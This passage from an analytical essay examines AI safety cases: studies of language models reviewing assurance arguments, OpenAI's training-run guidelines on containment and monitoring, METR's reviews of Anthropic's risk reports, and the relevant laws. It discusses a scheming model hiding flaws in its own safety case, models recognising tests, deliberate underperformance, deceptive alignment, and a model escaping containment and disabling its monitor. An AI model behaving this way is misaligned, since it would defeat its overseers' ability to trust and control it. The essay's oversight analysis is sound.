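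This gave an estimated total of about 70 defeaters for lists of about 40, and about 30 for the 20 most important. Bloomfield calls the numbers "not meaningful" and offers them only as a hint of an approach. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but the two models probably learned from much of the same text. If they tend to find the same defeaters and miss the same ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on someone's judgment of when two defeaters are the same. For example, ChatGPT objected that abstract models in general can hide defects, while Gemini Pro objected to one particular model that left out timing and hardware failures. Bloomfield also reports that the models missed the defeater he considered most important, although they found the general class it belongs to.

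Experimenters could create a partial answer key by planting errors in good arguments, for example by replacing "found every hazard" with "was adequate". They could then count how many of these errors a reviewer finds. None of these studies planted errors, though the duplicate labels in the pump case served as an accidental test.

### Assurance cases as graphs

An argument diagram is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of nodes joined by links. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) collected 46 cases written by people and 217 generated by language models. They trained graph neural networks, which combine each node's text with information from its neighbours, on two tasks.

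The first task was to predict whether two nodes of a case are linked. The researchers measured how often a program ranks a real link above a pair of nodes with no link, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best network trained only on human-written cases scored 0.855, or 0.677 without the part that uses the graph. Three small language models that read only the text scored between 0.51 and 0.59. The best network scored 0.667 on human-written cases when it was trained only on machine-written ones.

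These networks learn which boxes authors usually connect, not which connections are justified. Many real cases conclude that all hazards are managed because the search for hazards was adequate. That inference is invalid, but a network might well predict the link because it is common. Ikhwantri and Marijan warn that predicting links does not ensure logical soundness.

Their further conclusion, that GPT-4o's cases match the human versions better in content than in structure, is doubtful. Their measure of content pairs up as many nodes as possible without requiring any minimum similarity, so it mostly measures whether the machine case has enough nodes. The average similarity of the texts was only 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers also had GPT-4o add the links to its cases in a separate step, which may account for the structural differences.

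The second task was to tell whether a person or a machine had written a case. The best networks were right about 97% of the time, but the test set contained 61 machine cases and only 11 human ones, so a program that always answered "machine" would be right 85% of the time. In addition, most of the human cases were safety arguments for drones, in a different format from the machine cases, and the networks may have recognised the format or the subject. Ikhwantri and Marijan want to use such a detector to flag cases for closer human inspection. Rejecting an argument merely because a machine wrote it would be the genetic fallacy, which is in the 2006 taxonomy.

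### Defeater cards

Reviewers who collect doubts from people and models need to keep track of them. Gohar and colleagues designed defeater cards for this in June 2026. They drew 16 criteria for good records from 46 papers and organized the card under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. "Who" covers the people or tools that examined the defeater and the people's expertise, so a later reader can tell whether a doubt came from a pilot or a language model. "How" covers the response, its limits and any residual risk.

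The cards are meant to make people write specific objections. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." One sample card concerns a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to detect other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it.

With this much detail, readers can also check the card itself. According to the sample card, delays of more than 1.5 seconds violated a 2-second limit. This does not follow, since a 1.6-second delay would be within the limit. The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing near the sun, may reduce glare but does nothing about radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause.

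Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team tries to make its case look robust by recording many minor doubts and leaving out the serious ones. Language models could make this easier because they can produce any number of minor doubts almost instantly.

### A model judging a case about models

The newest language model in any of these studies was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in spring 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the GSN review or the defeater study with a stronger model. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4.1 and would probably now do much better at tasks such as finding duplicate labels, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Measuring how well they judge an inference would still require better answer keys than these studies had.

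Suppose a developer asks a language model to review the argument that the model itself is safe, and it reports no serious flaws. That report supports the argument only if the model is a competent and honest reviewer. But a scheming model would have a reason not to report a flaw, so relying on its honesty comes close to assuming what the case is supposed to prove. The developer can avoid this circularity by using a different model, but then needs evidence that the second model is reliable, and both models may miss the same flaws if they were trained on similar data.

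A language model's review is hard to rely on mainly when the model finds no flaws. If it points out a missing premise, engineers can check the argument themselves, but a report of no flaws gives them nothing specific to check. Treating that report as evidence of a good argument is arguing from ignorance, unless someone has measured how often the model finds flaws of the relevant kind.

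## OpenAI's guidelines for training safety cases and what the law requires

Most safety cases for AI models support a decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for safety cases about whether to continue training a model, a decision that comes before release. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts.

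OpenAI wants structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier training run of this kind continues. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### What OpenAI asks for

Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, summarises the guidelines. The technical part covers three kinds of safeguard:

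- **Alignment training:** people and software review the training data, and AI agents find and repair faulty tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. Developers also track "metagaming", in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment:** developers secure both the isolated environment in which the model runs and the computers that host it, and keep attacking both to find weaknesses. They store records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.
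- **Monitoring:** software catches known types of misaligned behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

OpenAI asks that a second person write a dissent report with any flaws they find in the safety case and an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Finding a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, triggers plans to pause every affected run. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that leaders' performance reviews should cover the safety case and the response to any incident.

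The third part concerns serious misalignment incidents. Researchers should look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing one suspected part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. The company should publish its findings afterwards and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. Yang also reports that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released earlier that month, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

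### What a reviewer would have to add

The requirements that Bu and Yang report are for documentation and review. They do not include a written statement of each inference, so a reviewer would have to reconstruct the argument. One part of it might run like this:

- The monitor catches known types of misaligned behaviour.
- The run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- Therefore, misaligned behaviour during the run will not cause severe harm.

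This argument is invalid. The model might misbehave in a way nobody has seen before, so the monitor raises no alert. Or the monitor might raise an alert, and an engineer might acknowledge it within the time limit and then turn to something else while the run continues.

Let b stand for any misaligned action in the run that would cause severe harm unless someone stopped it. A valid version needs three premises:

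∀b Known(b)

∀b (Known(b) → Flagged(b))

∀b (Flagged(b) → Stopped(b))

Therefore ∀b Stopped(b)

The first premise has the same weakness as "hazard identification found every hazard". The second is stronger than OpenAI's requirement for a monitor with high recall, meaning one that flags a large share of the relevant behaviour. A monitor that flags 99% of such actions would still miss about ten in a thousand. The third premise requires people to respond correctly and quickly enough, and an acknowledgement doesn't show that they did either.

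An author could instead claim only that the chance of severe harm is below some limit, as Barrett and colleagues did for their fictional robot maker. Containment would then count as a second line of defence. But the author could not just multiply the two failure rates, because a model that escapes into the surrounding computers might also switch off the monitor.

The dissent report is the natural place to check whether a safety case's argument is valid. It resembles the counter-cases in the outside review of DeepMind's case, except that a colleague writes it. That colleague would have to look for a counterexample to each step. An independent risk estimate can't replace this check, because two people can reach the same number even if one of them reasons badly. The vetoes can't replace it either, because leaders who already believe that a run is safe may all approve an invalid argument for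 it.

The incident investigations also involve an inference from the cause of a past failure to the safety of the next training run. Suppose a model stops deceiving its grader once researchers leave a certain set of tasks out of training. If they changed nothing else and repeated the experiment often enough, they have good evidence that those tasks contributed to the deception. But it does not follow that the next run will be free of deception, because the model may learn the same habit from other tasks.

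### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of sabotage. In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. In March 2026, it accepted the overall conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of its alignment.

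METR's agreement is some reassurance to a reader who only wants to know whether the model was dangerous. But Anthropic could not safely reuse the criticised steps for its next model, because METR's agreement about one model does not fix them.

The doubt about test recognition is an undercutting defeater. If the model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, even if Anthropic reported every result accurately and the model is harmless. A reviewer can raise this doubt from the written report alone, but finding out how much recognition changed the results requires experiments on the model, or at least the developer's data.

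### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The law does not require an independent audit, or require anyone to check that a company's conclusion about risk follows from the evidence it discloses.

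New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These duties are also about disclosure, and a company could meet them even if its framework contained no argument that any particular model is safe.

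Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first law to do so. How much these audits test the logic of a company's safety case depends on what the auditors examine. If a company's framework says that it will run ten tests and release a model that passes them all, an auditor can confirm compliance by checking that the company ran the tests and followed its rule, without examining whether passing them makes the model safe.

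The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an assurance case. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must have a framework and send the EU's AI Office a model report for each model that poses systemic risk. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and state foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which amounts to naming possible defeaters in advance. The code also calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but mainly to test the model. The AI Office can question the justification, but the code does not require the Office's approval, or anyone else's finding that the argument is valid, before release.

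A company can use one document to address several of these rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU code. The framework's "systemic" risks include both the catastrophic risks defined in California and the systemic risks defined in the EU. An argument that covers only the Californian list would therefore not support a claim that all "systemic" risks are acceptable. The framework's risk assessment applies to models that OpenAI has released and to some that it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The September guidelines apply earlier, to the training run.

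*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to consider using safety cases to judge compliance with future rules. Some people in the industry now want to go further and require a company to halt development unless it can convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Such a rule would require someone to judge whether the conclusion of the company's argument follows from its premises.

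Westover (2026) opposes this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under great commercial pressure and would probably approve dangerous models. His prediction assumes that auditors will accept doubtful arguments. If they rejected every case that failed to convince them, development would stop because nobody would know how to make a convincing case. Westover lists an overlong pause among the lesser risks of the plan.

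His other main objection would apply even if auditors were perfect. A company's work can be unsafe even if deploying its model is safe, because thieves could steal the company's methods or a model it never released. He would rather have governments slow AI research directly while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. For example, governments could bar AI researchers from using models less than six months old in their work.

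### Can anyone define the system?

Researchers at the University of York with a background in safety assurance raise two further objections. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the methods of safety engineering can yet be applied to advanced AI. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. They can draw it too tightly and leave out risks they are responsible for, or too widely and have to answer for things they cannot control. They then specify the operating conditions in which the system has to be safe, and what counts as harm.

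An engineer can do all this for an infusion pump in an afternoon. The pump and its software are inside the boundary, and the hospital's electricity supply is outside it. The pump has to work on a ward, and harm means injury to a patient.

An AI agent might delegate part of its job to another company's model, leave a program running after it has finished, and persuade an employee to change a security setting. It is unclear which of these belong to the system. The operating conditions are also hard to specify, because the agent keeps changing them. Harm is hard to define too if the agent can influence what people want, and so whether they object to the result. Long thinks that such difficulties lead directly to the problems studied in agent foundations, theoretical research on what agents are and how they relate to their surroundings.

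This objection concerns the claims in a case more than the inferences between them. The claim "The system is acceptably safe in its intended conditions" is neither true nor false until someone has defined the system and the conditions.

One reply is that an author needs only definitions good enough for the decision at hand. For the robot maker's coding agent, Barrett and colleagues had to specify only one company, a period of three months and a threshold for harm. Huang's domain, the completed runs of one deployment, is also fairly precise. Some months before Long, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the novelty of AI is no reason to set established assurance methods aside. Engineers using those methods start by scoping the system and repeat the whole process throughout the system's life, so an early boundary can be useful even if it is wrong.

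But stipulating a boundary adds a premise, that the agent will stay inside it. The author can support this premise for an agent that can only read invoices and fill in a form. Supporting it is much harder for an agent that can write and run its own programs, particularly after the test incidents of 2026, in which models broke into real companies' systems. Long's objection is therefore strongest for the most capable agents.

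### Evidence from before the tests

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Most published sketches for AI concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, and their main evidence is that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

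They also object to the cyber template's claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack", because it rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. CAE allows this, but a written argument would have shown that a quick response does not establish "no risk".

Feakins and colleagues argue that the case for safety cases in AI depends on their record in other industries, and that this record is irrelevant if developers do not carry over the techniques those industries use. I agree, but the record must also be one of success. Otherwise the argument is an appeal to common practice, one of the fallacies in the 2006 taxonomy. The record includes failures such as the Nimrod aircraft that exploded in flight in 2006, which had a safety case.

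To show the alternative, the paper reworks published sketches into a basic safety argument about two hazardous events. One involves a model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The argument rests on a risk assessment, in which developers identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, decide what level is acceptable, and keep monitoring. Examples of early decisions include changing the training to limit weapons-related capabilities, and asking, before building a new kind of model, whether better performance justifies losing the ability to follow the model's reasoning.

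Such decisions can strengthen a premise that tests support only weakly. Suppose a model fails every question about making a nerve agent, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it is failing on purpose. If the developer can show that it removed the relevant chemistry from the training data, deliberate failure becomes a less likely explanation. The inference is still inductive, because the model might work out the missing steps from ordinary chemistry.

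Defenders of the sketches can reply that Goemans and colleagues deliberately began with the simplest kind of argument. They can also point out that Feakins and colleagues themselves quote a statement from an earlier framework that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing training. OpenAI's guidelines now move toward that use.

A more basic reply is that AI developers cannot foresee all of a model's abilities, so they cannot rely on design as aircraft engineers do and must rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues also want to keep those tests. The disagreement is over how much confidence a record of careful development can add when developers could not predict what the model would be like. For deceptive alignment, it may add very little. Developers can remove a chemistry textbook from the training data, but nobody knows what they could remove to guarantee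 that a model is honest.
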